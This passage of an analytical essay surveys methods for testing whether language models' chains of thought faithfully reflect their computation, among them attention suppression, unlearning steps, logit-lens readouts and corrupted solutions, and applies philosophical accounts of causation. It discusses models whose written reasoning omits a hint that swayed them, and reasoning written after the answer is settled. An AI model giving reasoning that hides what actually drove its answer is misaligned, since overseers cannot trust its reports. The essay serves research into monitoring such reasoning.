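Both AttriCoT and attention suppression feed the model the original text, regardless of what it would have written itself. Suppose a researcher removes "17 × 24 = 408" from the theatre problem and keeps "408 − 380 = 28". If the model can work out the product without writing it down, it still gives "408" a high probability, and the removed line gets a low importance score. If it can't, it gives "408" a low probability, but it can then use the "408" in the text to predict "28", so the removal affects only one token. If that token's probability falls from 90% to under 2%, its log probability falls by about 4, but averaged over a ten-token sentence, the importance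 is only about 0.4.

To evaluate AttriCoT, the researchers used it to rank earlier steps by their importance to a later step, then deleted the highest-ranked ones first, up to 20% of everything before the later step. If the ranking is good, the later step's log probability should drop quickly. They tested four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on five datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. Deleting steps in AttriCoT's order caused larger drops than using the order from an adapted version of Bogdan and colleagues' method in 19 of 20 model-dataset combinations. On GSM8K, the area under the curve of these drops was 3% to 19% larger.

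The evaluation deletes steps and measures the log probability of what follows, which favours AttriCoT because AttriCoT computes its own scores the same way. The adapted competitor also deletes text instead of suppressing attention, so the comparison can't show which intervention is better.

Deleting steps one at a time can miss redundant ones here too. A variant of AttriCoT also deletes random pairs of steps, but this improved the results only slightly. In a text with 100 parts, the variant deletes only about 2% of all possible pairs, and its linear model has no term for two steps that can replace each other.

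The paper also explores a cheaper variant that changes attention weights in a single layer. Let P be the total weight that a head gives to the hidden step, pₖ its weight on another token k, and vₖ the information it copies from that token. The remaining weights have to add up to 1 again, so the head's new output is

output = Σ [pₖ / (1 − P)] × vₖ, summed over all visible tokens k

Say a head gives half its weight to "17 × 24 = 408", 30% to a later sentence that repeats the 408, and 20% to the question. Once the first sentence is hidden, the repetition gets 60% and the question gets 40%. The intervention itself has doubled the weight on the repetition. The network's final normalization can similarly amplify whatever remains after a head is removed.

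This variant scored only 35% to 51% as high as AttriCoT on GSM8K. It takes a shortcut from one layer to the logits, which probably reduces its accuracy. It also leaves the internal representations of later steps unchanged, even though the model computed them while the hidden step was still visible.

### How hidden content still gets through

Hiding a sentence doesn't hide later sentences that repeat its content. In the base-16 chain, sentence 32 ends with 419,430, and sentence 33 repeats that number. If sentence 32 is hidden, the model can still copy the number from sentence 33 when it sets out to take the number's logarithm in sentence 35.

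Content can also survive in the numbers a model stores for each token it reads, which later tokens use when they attend to that token. Sentence 33 attended to sentence 32, so the numbers stored for sentence 33 may contain information from sentence 32 that isn't in sentence 33's text. If a researcher hides sentence 32 only while the model produces its answer and reuses the stored numbers for everything in between, any such information still reaches the answer. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this by hiding the sentence from all later tokens and recomputing the numbers for those tokens.

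Reusing stored states can be reasonable when the goal is to isolate a direct effect. Researchers freeze later components inside a network for the same reason. Bogdan and colleagues also describe their measure as a direct effect, but it is direct only with respect to the text, because the states behind the words between two sentences change even though the words stay the same.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, provide some evidence on how much the stored states matter. They hid the question from the final answer's tokens to make the answer rely on the written reasoning. They prove that this removes the direct route from question to answer, but point out that information already stored with the reasoning remains. In one test, they swapped in a different question and kept the reasoning text. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on 35.8% of school science questions when the new question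 was visible to the answer tokens, but on only 1.8% when it was hidden. If the model read the reasoning with the new question in view, its stored states could have let that question affect the answer, but they rarely did.

In a version of the model that Wang and colleagues had trained to follow its reasoning, hiding the question also gave nearly the same accuracy (94.4%) as deleting it and recomputing the states (93.8%), a difference of three questions in 500. The leak looks small here, but the reasoning text in such tasks often nearly states the answer, so the stored states have little to add. The result might be different if an intermediate step were hidden instead.

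Hiding text can also cause failures. On yes-or-no questions, the share of the trained model's answers that changed after a swap rose from 23% to 65% when the whole question was hidden. Wang and colleagues explain that the model may no longer be able to identify which claim to judge.

### A hint that is no longer there

Macar and colleagues tested how much influence can survive in the text alone. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

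They then cut each chain after its first sentence, its second sentence and so on. They placed each fragment after the same question without the hint and had the model finish each one 100 times. The model computed all its states from a prompt that didn't contain the hint, so any remaining influence of the hint had to come through the written sentences.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as the fragment got longer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all the chains they collected, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

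Part of the gradual rise may come from the choice of chains, which all ended in the hinted answer. A fragment that stops just before a conclusion usually leads to it, with or without a hint. Comparing these chains with ones that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much of the rise the hint explains. The drop in "Wait" doesn't have this problem because it comes from the full set of chains.

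A reasoning step can leave traces in the same way. Suppose an early sentence leads the model to skip a check. Hiding that sentence afterwards doesn't add the missing check, so the answer may stay the same even though the sentence helped to determine it. Attention suppression measures how much the model still reads a sentence, given everything the sentence has already caused it to write.

### Erasing a step from the weights

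Even with the text under control, a model can often work out a hidden step from what it knows. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, try to remove that knowledge from the model's weights. Their method is called FUR, for "faithfulness by unlearning reasoning steps":

1. The model writes a chain of thought and answers a multiple-choice question. It also answers the question directly, without reasoning.
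2. The researchers split the chain into sentences and choose one.
3. They train the model for five rounds to make this sentence less probable. They count only content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, so that the model doesn't lose its general ability to write out reasoning. The training changes only one matrix in each MLP layer, a part that often seems to store facts. A penalty keeps the model's predictions stable on four reasoning steps from other questions.
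4. They ask the altered model for a direct answer and compare it with the original direct answer.
5. They return to the original model and repeat the procedure with the next sentence.

FUR counts a whole chain as faithful if erasing even one of its sentences changes the answer. The altered model answers without a chain of thought, so it can't copy the step from the text or write it again.

Tutek and colleagues tested two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini. None is a reasoning model, and their chains had about five steps. For comparison, the researchers also had another model insert a mistake into one step of the text and checked whether the answer changed. Each cell gives the share of chains with a changed answer, first for unlearning and then for the inserted mistake.

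| Model | ARC-Challenge (science) | OpenBookQA (science) | Sports | StrategyQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40% / 16% | 44% / 18% | 29% / 30% | 31% / 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% / 31% | 69% / 46% | 65% / 65% | 71% / 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% / 32% | 60% / 36% | 45% / 37% | 48% / 30% |
| Phi-3-mini | 39% / 28% | 46% / 38% | 54% / 52% | 22% / 50% |

Unlearning changed more answers than inserting mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations. Tutek and colleagues suggest that tests on the text may underestimate how faithful the reasoning is, which would be expected if models often recover from damaged text. However, the tests also differ in that the model still has a chain of thought to read after an inserted mistake but answers without one after unlearning.

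### Incomplete erasure and collateral damage

The unlearning is only partial, lowering the probability of the targeted sentence by an average of 19% to 72%, depending on the model and dataset. Tutek and colleagues did not aim for 100%, because that would probably damage the model's ability to write fluently. Unlearning was weakest for Phi-3-mini on StrategyQA, which also has the lowest share of changed answers in the table, at 22%. That low share may reflect the weak unlearning more than the model's reasoning.

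A changed answer could also come from general damage to the model. To check for this, Tutek and colleagues ran the altered models on a broad knowledge test, where accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. They also gave the models 20 other questions from the same dataset, and 95% to 99.5% of those answers stayed the same.

Small amounts of damage can add up, though, because a single changed answer is enough to classify a chain as faithful. If each unlearning run changes 3% of unrelated answers, and the runs are independent, a chain with five steps has a 14% chance of at least one accidental change. For Mistral-7B on the sports questions, where 5.2% of unrelated answers changed, the same calculation gives 23%, about half of the 45% in the table. For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, it gives 8%, compared with 40% in the table. Accidental changes are therefore unlikely to explain the whole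 result, but they could inflate it noticeably. The estimate for the sports questions may be too high, because those questions share a lot of knowledge, so the erased fact may sometimes have been relevant to the other questions.

Stronger unlearning correlated with more changed answers (0.935). Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also does more damage, as they acknowledge, and that alone would produce the same pattern.

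When the altered models wrote out their reasoning again, the new chain supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of the cases examined, so in those cases the model hadn't simply rebuilt its old argument. But the researchers examined only cases in which the direct and the reasoned answer had both changed to the same option. They left out cases in which a model lost its direct answer but recovered it by reasoning in writing, which is the kind of re-derivation most relevant here.

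FUR's most important restriction is that it covers only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, because the assumption that the written reasoning matches what the model does silently is plausible only for those questions. This excludes every question on which writing out the reasoning changed the answer. FUR can show that a direct answer depends on knowledge the chain mentions, but not whether the model needed to write that knowledge down.

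If the answer doesn't change, the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another route to the answer, or the step may not have mattered. Tutek and colleagues therefore call their figures a lower bound on faithfulness. The bound holds only if the changed answers changed because the step's content was erased.

### Do tests on text and tests on weights agree?

Tutek and colleagues call tests that edit the text contextual and tests that edit the weights parametric. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds by training models to do well on one test. They had three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters write several chains for each question, then scored the chains with that test. They trained each model on its best chains, in some runs also using the worst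 as counterexamples, and scored the trained model with all the tests. For the unlearning test, they replaced FUR's yes-or-no result with the share of steps whose erasure changes the answer.

Training for a contextual test raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training for the unlearning test raised contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of test are linked, but unlearning is the more reliable target for training.

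The evidence for a link is stronger than the evidence for a difference in reliability. The success rates are 83% in one direction and 85% in the other. The second figure leaves out five results from a Llama training run that did unusually badly on the contextual tests, and counting those as failures would lower it to 78%. The gains from contextual training did vary widely, from about a fifth to four fifths of the improvement in the unlearning score that direct training achieved. But training for unlearning didn't always help either, and on OpenBookQA it lowered the average score on a test that paraphrases the reasoning.

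The two kinds of test also differ in which chains they rank highest. In a closer analysis, only one to three of the 20 chains whose unlearning scores improved most were also in the top 20 for any given contextual test. So average scores on the tests can rise and fall together even when the results for a particular chain differ.

Unlearning is also unreliable for mathematics and code. Sun and colleagues point out that numbers and operators are general-purpose symbols, so suppressing them doesn't reliably erase a particular step and may disrupt the same operations elsewhere. Training a model to avoid "17 × 24 = 408" could make it worse at multiplication in general. This limits FUR's usefulness for studying re-derivation, since much of the evidence that models rebuild missing steps comes from mathematics problems.

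### Which routes stay open

A removed step can still affect the answer if the model writes it again, copies it from later text, reads it from stored states or works it out without writing it down. The table compares the methods above and adds repeated resampling.

| Method | Writing it again | Copying it from later text | Reading it from stored states | Working it out silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
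| Attention suppression, later states recomputed | closed | open | closed | open |
| Attention suppression for the answer only | closed | open | open | open |
| Deleting a step and keeping the later text (AttriCoT) | closed | open | closed | open |
| Repeated resampling | closed for similar wording | closed for similar wording | closed | open |
| Unlearning and a direct answer (FUR) | closed | closed | closed | harder, but still open |

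## If removing a step changes nothing, was the step recovered or never used?

None of the methods covered so far fully prevents a model from working out a missing step without writing it down. If the answer stays the same after a step is removed, the model may have recovered the step, or the step may never have mattered. In experiments on finished chains, the model may also have copied the answer from the last line. Each explanation has good evidence in some settings.

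### Text written after the answer is settled

The argument that a model never used some of its reasoning text rests on comparing what the model writes with what researchers can read from its activations at the same moment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, using nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven reasoning benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model had to predict the next token from there. At the end of each reasoning step, they read off the probability of the correct answer and treated the answer as settled if that probability was above 30%.

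They also checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. Each step therefore has two yes-or-no labels, and the timing agreement is the share of steps where the two match. It averaged 61.9% and varied much more between tasks than between models, from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning task, to over 90% for some smaller models on other benchmarks.

The researchers counted roughly 168,000 mismatches. They call 58% of these confabulated steps, where the labels disagree and the probability of the answer hardly moves. They interpret these steps as text the model writes after it has settled on an answer.

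To find out whether the model still uses such text, they replaced one confabulated step in each of 1,733 chains with the same number of tokens from a confabulated step in another problem. They left the rest of the chain in place and asked for the answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a neighbouring step lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and replacing a random one lowered it by 2.1.

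The difference is in the direction one would expect if the model didn't use confabulated steps, but it is small. Removing even the comparison steps lowered accuracy by only two points, so nearly every step looks dispensable by this test. Many of the steps also came after the answer was settled, and the model could still copy the answer from any later line that stated it. The average also combines opposite results, since accuracy rose by 9.7 points on a task about tracking shuffled objects and fell by 8.8 on PrOntoQA's logic puzzles.

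The test also can't rule out that the overwritten text was a useful check. Suppose the theatre chain ends with "28 + 380 = 408, so that's right." Replacing this sentence changes nothing because the subtraction was already correct, but if the model had subtracted wrongly, the check could have led it to correct the answer.

In a related experiment, Li and colleagues cut 2,088 chains at a confabulated step and forced the model to answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step and 2.8 points higher than after a cut nearby. However, they had chosen the confabulated step where the readout gave the correct answer its highest probability, which makes higher accuracy more likely. On the mathematics and graduate-level science benchmarks, accuracy was no higher than after a nearby cut.

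### What the readout can miss

The logit lens estimates the next token, which is rarely the final answer at the end of a reasoning step. A low reading therefore doesn't show that the model has no answer yet. Li and colleagues add that the lens may miss answers that the model spreads over several tokens or stores in a form that the unembedding can't decode. The reading also tracks only the correct answer, so it wouldn't show that a model had settled on a wrong one.

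As the paper describes them, confabulated steps require a disagreement and a stable probability, so a step could also qualify because the text already contains the answer while the readout stays low. This may be common, because 85% of confabulated steps occurred without premature convergence, the paper's term for a readout that settles on the answer at least two steps before the text gives it. Timing agreement was also almost unrelated to a separate measure of how early the model commits (a correlation of 0.05). A low agreement score is therefore weak evidence that the answer came early.

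ProsQA illustrates the difficulty. Agreement is lowest there, and in one example the readout settles at the first step. Yet models answer almost none of these questions correctly without written reasoning and over 94% with it, so the chain as a whole clearly contributes to the answers, whatever the readout detects at step one.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the signal affects the output, by changing the residual stream along the direction d that belongs to the answer token:

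new stream = old stream − α × (old stream · d) × d

The intervention deletes the signal when α = 1. In one 32-billion-parameter model, it changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of 20 cases. But the researchers tried α = 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever had the largest effect. At α = 10, the intervention reverses the signal and makes it nine times its original size, which is a much more drastic change than deleting it.

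### Copying the last line

Corruption studies often use chains that end in a line such as "The answer is 28." In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested how much of the measured effect comes from that line alone. Garcia took worked solutions to GSM8K problems, corrupted the first, middle or last third by swapping operators and changing numbers, and gave them to Qwen 2.5-3B. Garcia then repeated the experiment with the answer line replaced by a sentence that contained no answer.

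| Solution | Intact | First third corrupted | Middle third corrupted | Last third corrupted | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With answer line | 97% | 98% | 97% | 21% | 6% |
| Without answer line | 96% | 94% | 90% | 92% | 6% |

Corrupting the last third lowered the score by 76 points with the answer line present, but by only 4 points without it. The comparison is approximate because the first row uses 100 problems and the second uses 300. A researcher who saw only the first row would conclude that the model calculates in the last third and ignores the rest.

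In the second row, corrupting any one third of the solution lowers the score by 2 to 6 points. These drops add up to 12 points, but having no solution at all lowers the score by 90. The solution is essential even though no single third is. Presumably the model compensates by recalculating a damaged part from the other two, or by reading a later result that is still correct.

Garcia also varied the reasoning and the answer line independently. Each cell gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, followed by that of Qwen3-8B.

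| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% / 100% | 40% / 35% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% / 99% | 2% / 5% |

When the answer line is correct, the reasoning above it has little effect on accuracy. Garcia concludes that the models mainly follow the stated answer, and the left column supports this. In the right column, however, correct reasoning raises accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one. So the models can use the reasoning, but accuracy doesn't reveal this when a correct answer line makes the reasoning unnecessary.

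When the models wrote their own solutions, the reasoning steps clearly helped. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step and forced it to answer. The model was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% after the complete chain, so the answer was not settled early, at least on these problems.

The finding applies to chains with an explicit answer line and mostly to smaller models. In one version of the test, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer line 59% of the time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 30% of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B only 1%. The effect also depends on position. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time.

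Removing the line can also cause new problems. Garcia's first replacement sentence, which mentioned verifying the computation, made Qwen 2.5-7B put the wrong sign on 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence worked better, but accuracy on intact solutions still fell from 61% to 27%. Among the 76 problems the model solved in both formats, late corruption lowered accuracy by 11 points with the line removed, compared with 97 points with it present.

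A stated result may even distort a new calculation. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, changed one digit of the product in its reasoning, and returned the end of that reasoning as its "previous thought." R1 recalculated and wrote the correct partial results, but then gave the altered product as their sum. On six word problems, R1 and two other models always adopted the altered digit, OpenAI's o1 did so about a third of the time, and o3-mini never did. The sample is tiny and the models date from early 2025 or before, but the example suggests that a recalculation in the text may not be independent of the earlier result.

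### Finding steps that can go

Choosing suitable questions and deleting the stated answers first can limit both problems. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* does this for five reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. It keeps only mathematics questions that a model fails in at least four of five attempts without reasoning. It then deletes every step that states the answer or is enough by itself to produce it, and discards chains that no longer lead to the right answer.

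On the larger benchmark, that last filter removed about two-thirds of the correct chains from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, because only 938 of 2,808 still worked. Forced-answering results on ordinary chains may therefore depend largely on a few sentences that give the answer away.

The search for removable steps then goes as follows:

1. Cut the chain at the first point where the model can already give the right answer.
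2. Use gradients to estimate how strongly each step influences each later one. Discard steps that have little direct or indirect influence on the final step, and label them removable.
3. Try to delete the remaining steps one at a time, starting with the least influential.
4. Accept a deletion if at least four of five forced answers are still correct and the shortened text is still reasonably probable according to the model.
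5. Label the steps that survive as important.

The surviving core made up 18% to 31% of the shortened chain on average, depending on the model and benchmark. But deleting steps in random order gave cores nearly as small, at 22% to 33%. One would expect this if a chain contains several possible cores, because the order of deletion then determines which of two equivalent steps survives, as it does in automated circuit searches. So a step is removable relative to a particular order of deletions, and it may well have contributed to the original answer.

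The paper also reports that a small classifier that reads a model's activations during a step can predict whether the step is labelled removable or important with 80% to 84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier needs no later text, so the information is available before the model writes the steps that might use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from the text alone, was right about the same steps at most 60% of the time. Classifier accuracy was broadly similar with labels from the random deletions, so the result doesn't depend on the gradient ranking.

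According to the title, models "know" what is important, but a classifier shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. The labels also come from forced answers, where a step counts as removable if the model can do without it, either because it never used the step or because it can silently work out the same content. The classifier may therefore be partly detecting steps that are easy to reconstruct.

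### Does the influence of steps decline along the chain?

If models settle on an answer before they finish writing, late steps should matter less than early ones. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. They corrupted one step, cut off everything after it and compared the margin by which the model preferred the right answer:

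effect = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any other token. The paper divides both margins by a constant meant to make models comparable, but this constant cancels out in the formula. An effect of 50 means half the margin is gone, and a negative effect means the corruption increased the model's preference for the right answer.

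Ye and colleagues report that the effect peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and then falls. They suggest that the remaining steps contribute little and could be cut. But by the paper's own step counts, only three of the nine combinations of model and task peak within that range. On PrOntoQA, two of the three models peak at the last step, so no decline can follow.

Where the effect does decline, the late steps may still have been useful. Suppose the theatre chain ends "408 − 380 = 28. So 28 seats stay empty", and the researcher changes 28 to 38 in the last sentence. The model can still find 28 in the sentence before. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect can mean the earlier steps were already sufficient. Their design may also exaggerate some of the large effects, because the corrupted step is always the last line before the answer, which is where Garcia found that models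 copy most.

Gemma-2-9B is the clearest example of a model whose answers don't seem to depend on correct reasoning. It got 99% of PrOntoQA questions right, and corrupting its reasoning increased its preference for the right answer by about half on average. This is evidence that the model didn't derive the answer from those steps, but not that it ignored them, because corrupting ignored text would have had no effect.

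### When the test changes how the model solves the problem

All of these experiments assume that a model solves the damaged problem in the same way as the intact one. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) questioned this assumption using additions of two three-digit numbers. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a set of 256 chains in a fixed format that adds the second number one digit at a time. They then changed a digit in one step and checked whether the next result changed accordingly.

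It did so in 39% of cases on average. Even when the model only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original one. When the researchers let it continue reasoning, it openly corrected the error in 73% of the 60 continuations they read and carried the error through to the end in 3%. In another 10%, it added a detour that led back to the right answer, and in 13% it gave the right answer even though its written steps did not support it.

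The researchers next altered the number's internal representation at a single layer, without changing the text. Changes in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered result, while changes in earlier or later layers mostly left the original result in place. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check whether the number fits the rest of the chain, and that if it doesn't, the model gets the result another way, such as from the original question. A change in the middle layers would come too late for this check but early enough to affect the result. They also ran the model with attention patterns recorded from undisturbed chains, and report that this too changed which route the model used.

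If this explanation is correct, a model can use a step in an ordinary run but stop using it because the researcher damaged it. The unchanged answer would then show how the model handles damaged text, which may differ from how it handles text it wrote itself. The evidence comes mainly from one step of a very simple task, which the model may be able to do without writing out the steps. Changing the middle layers might also transfer more than the digit, such as part of a calculation.

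### Five checks for an unchanged answer

Together, the controls in these studies suggest five checks, in order. Suppose that deleting the earlier line "17 × 24 = 408" had no effect.

A researcher can check how accurate the model is without written reasoning. If it usually answers correctly from the question alone, it can probably multiply without writing out the steps, so the unchanged answer doesn't show whether the deleted step was used. The researcher should then switch to harder problems. If the model usually fails without written reasoning, the reasoning as a whole matters, although the deleted line may not.

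The remaining text may restate the 408 or the final answer, so the researcher should delete those restatements too and repeat the test. If the answers now change, the product mattered and the model had been getting it from elsewhere in the text. If they don't, copying is not the explanation. The researcher should also try more than one replacement sentence, given what happened with Garcia's.

To check whether the model re-derives a deleted step, a researcher can resample from the cut and search the rollouts for the step's result. If the result keeps reappearing, the model has re-derived it. This doesn't prove that the answer depends on it, because sentences with little effect can also reappear, as those about survival did in the blackmail experiment. Counterfactual++ importance is meant to test for that dependence.

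One test is to compare forced answering with continued reasoning. Both need a control with the line left in, because a forced answer may be wrong simply because much of the problem is still unsolved. The table compares results with and without the line.

| Forced answer | Answer after continued reasoning | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Worse without the line | Unchanged | The line supplied something that the model can rebuild in writing |
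| Unchanged | Worse without the line | The line guided later reasoning, for example by prompting a check |
| Right in both cases | Unchanged | Silent recovery, or a line that the model never used |
| Wrong in both cases | Unchanged | Too much work remains for forced answering to be informative |

The researcher can delete the line together with any steps that might replace it, such as a later check that repeats the multiplication. If deleting them together has a larger effect than the sum of deleting each one separately, that suggests the steps can substitute for each other. If nothing changes, it becomes more likely that the model never used any of them. The researcher also needs to delete the same number of unrelated steps as a control, because removing enough text will disrupt any chain, and should vary the order of deletion.

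Two explanations can fit the results of all five checks. The model may have read 408 from the page in the ordinary run and multiplied silently only when the line was missing. Or it may have multiplied silently every time and never used the written line. In both cases, the forced answers are right, the product need not reappear, and joint deletion changes nothing. Neither attention suppression nor unlearning reliably rules out silent multiplication. Finding 408 in the activations before the model writes it would show that the model could multiply silently, but not that it relied on doing so once the number was on the page.

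Changing the number can sometimes show that the model used the step, but not that it ignored it. If the line is changed to 418 and the model answers 38, it has used the written product, at least in that run. If it still answers 28, it may have ignored the line all along or rejected it because the number was wrong. The same holds for the additions that Kang and colleagues studied. The 39% of altered digits that carried over are evidence of use, while the cases in which the original result survived fit either explanation.

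## Does a part that would have been replaced still count as a cause?

Suppose a researcher showed that the model read 408 from the page in the ordinary run, but would have multiplied silently if the line had been missing. It would still be unclear whether the line caused the answer, because the number came from the line but the answer would have been the same without it. The "true effect" of a part can mean either what it contributed in the actual run or what would have changed in its absence. For a part with a good backup, these amounts differ greatly, and further measurement will not change that. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1970s.

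### The but-for test and where it fails

The usual test for whether A caused B is whether B would have happened without A. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls this the but-for test and describes it as perhaps the most widely used one in tort law. Lewis built a philosophical theory on the same idea in *Causation* (1973). If B would not have happened without A, then B causally depends on A, which is enough to make A a cause of B. But Lewis did not think this dependence was required, because A can cause B even when B would have happened anyway.

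One such case is overdetermination. Eight soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and any one bullet would have killed him. He would still have died if any one soldier had not fired, so according to the test no soldier caused his death. Lewis set these symmetrical cases aside because he had no firm opinion about them.

Opinions are much firmer about preemption, where one candidate produces the effect and the other would have produced it otherwise. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other sees this and doesn't fire. In Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The first assassin's shot and Suzy's throw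 are clearly causes, but both fail the but-for test.

Lewis argued that a chain of dependence is enough for causation, which explains why the first assassin counts as a cause. By the time the bullet is halfway to its target, the second assassin has already held back, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. This doesn't explain why Suzy's throw counts as a cause, because Billy's rock is on its way the whole time, so the shattering never depends on hers.

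In his later postscripts to *Causation*, Lewis argues against describing the effect so finely that a death from eight bullets differs from a death from seven. Every soldier would then have made a difference, but a ninth soldier who refused to shoot would also have caused the death, since his bullet would have altered it slightly too. Hall adds a case with no difference at all, however finely the effect is described. Suzy's throw is still a cause of the bottle breaking, even though Billy also threw a "Smart Rock" with an onboard computer, which would have broken the bottle in exactly the same way at exactly the same time if her throw had been off.

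Logits are only a finer measure of the effect than answers are, so the same point applies to them. The small drop in the IOI margin after the name movers are removed shows how far the compensation fell short, not how much those heads contributed in the intact model. If the compensation had been perfect, the logits would not have changed either.

### Holding the backup still

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual causation" that handles preemption. It describes a situation by variables and by equations that say how each variable depends on others. In the version that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

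1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There are other variables, possibly none, such that if they keep the values they actually had and the event is changed, the outcome no longer happens.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous. (Dropping a match and sneezing does not count as a cause of a fire if dropping the match is enough.)

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws.

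The same reasoning applies to a network with a primary component P and a backup B. Each outputs 1 or 0, and B outputs 1 only when P outputs 0. The network's answer is right if either outputs 1.

| | P | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 1 | 0 | right |
| P removed, B free to respond | 0 | 1 | right |
| P removed, B held at 0 | 0 | 0 | wrong |

An ordinary ablation compares the first two rows and finds no effect. P counts as an actual cause because of the last row, which is the yes-or-no equivalent of freezing a backup. Lewis's chain supports the same conclusion. If a researcher deletes the name movers' output from the residual stream after the last backup head has finished, the backups can no longer respond, and with the normalization fixed, the logit falls by the full direct effect.

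The result is different in cases of overdetermination, where P and B both output 1 regardless of each other. If P is deleted while B is held at its actual value, the answer stays right. Neither is therefore a cause alone, but the pair is, and Halpern calls each member part of a cause. Earlier versions of the definition counted P and B as individual causes because they allowed B to be set to a value it did not actually have.

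The definition works only if the model of the situation contains the right variables. *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl's original paper, points out that a model recording only who threw cannot distinguish Suzy's case from one in which both rocks hit at once. The model also needs variables that record which rock hit. Likewise, a list of which deletions change the answer can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination in a network. A researcher also needs to know what each component contributed in the intact run.

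### Backup heads, repeated facts and rewritten steps

Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. The IOI backups resemble the second assassin more than they resemble Billy, because the name movers reduce the backups' attention to names and so stop them before they do much. The match is imperfect because the backups contribute a little even in the intact model. The part of the Hydra effect that comes from reduced erasure isn't preemption, since no component was in reserve to supply the missing contribution.

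Two sentences that state the same fact overdetermine a later step only if the model draws on both. Suppose a chain of thought contains "17 × 24 = 408" and "The theatre has 408 seats", and a later subtraction uses 408. Deleting either sentence leaves the number available in the other. But if the model copies the number from the second sentence alone, the first is a preempted source for the subtraction. The first may still be an indirect cause if the model copied the number from it into the second.

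When a model writes a deleted step again, this is a case of preemption over time. The model doesn't repeat the multiplication while 408 is on the page, but it does once the line is deleted. The backup cause is the same network on a later pass. If that backup were held inactive, as it was in the original run, the product would never reappear. Counterfactual++ importance is meant to capture this condition, but it selects runs in which the content didn't reappear, whereas Halpern's definition requires an intervention that prevents it from reappearing.

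When a model samples its output, deleting a step may change only the probability of an answer. Lewis later extended his theory to chance events. In that version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an effect depends on a cause if the effect's chance would have been much lower without the cause. Resampling measures roughly this change. Preemption remains a problem, though, because a model that rewrites a deleted step in 99% of rollouts may be almost as likely to answer correctly as it was before the deletion.

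### What ablation misses

Mueller argues that interpretability research has adopted the but-for test along with its defects, so single ablations systematically miss redundant causes. In one of his examples, two neurons feed a third whose output levels off. Either neuron alone is enough to bring the third close to its maximum, so removing one changes little. Measuring a continuous effect doesn't fully solve this, because researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, and both neurons can fall below it.

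Mueller argues that a faster search may not miss components at random, which matters when deciding whether the speed is worth the omissions. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will consistently overlook the kinds stored more redundantly.

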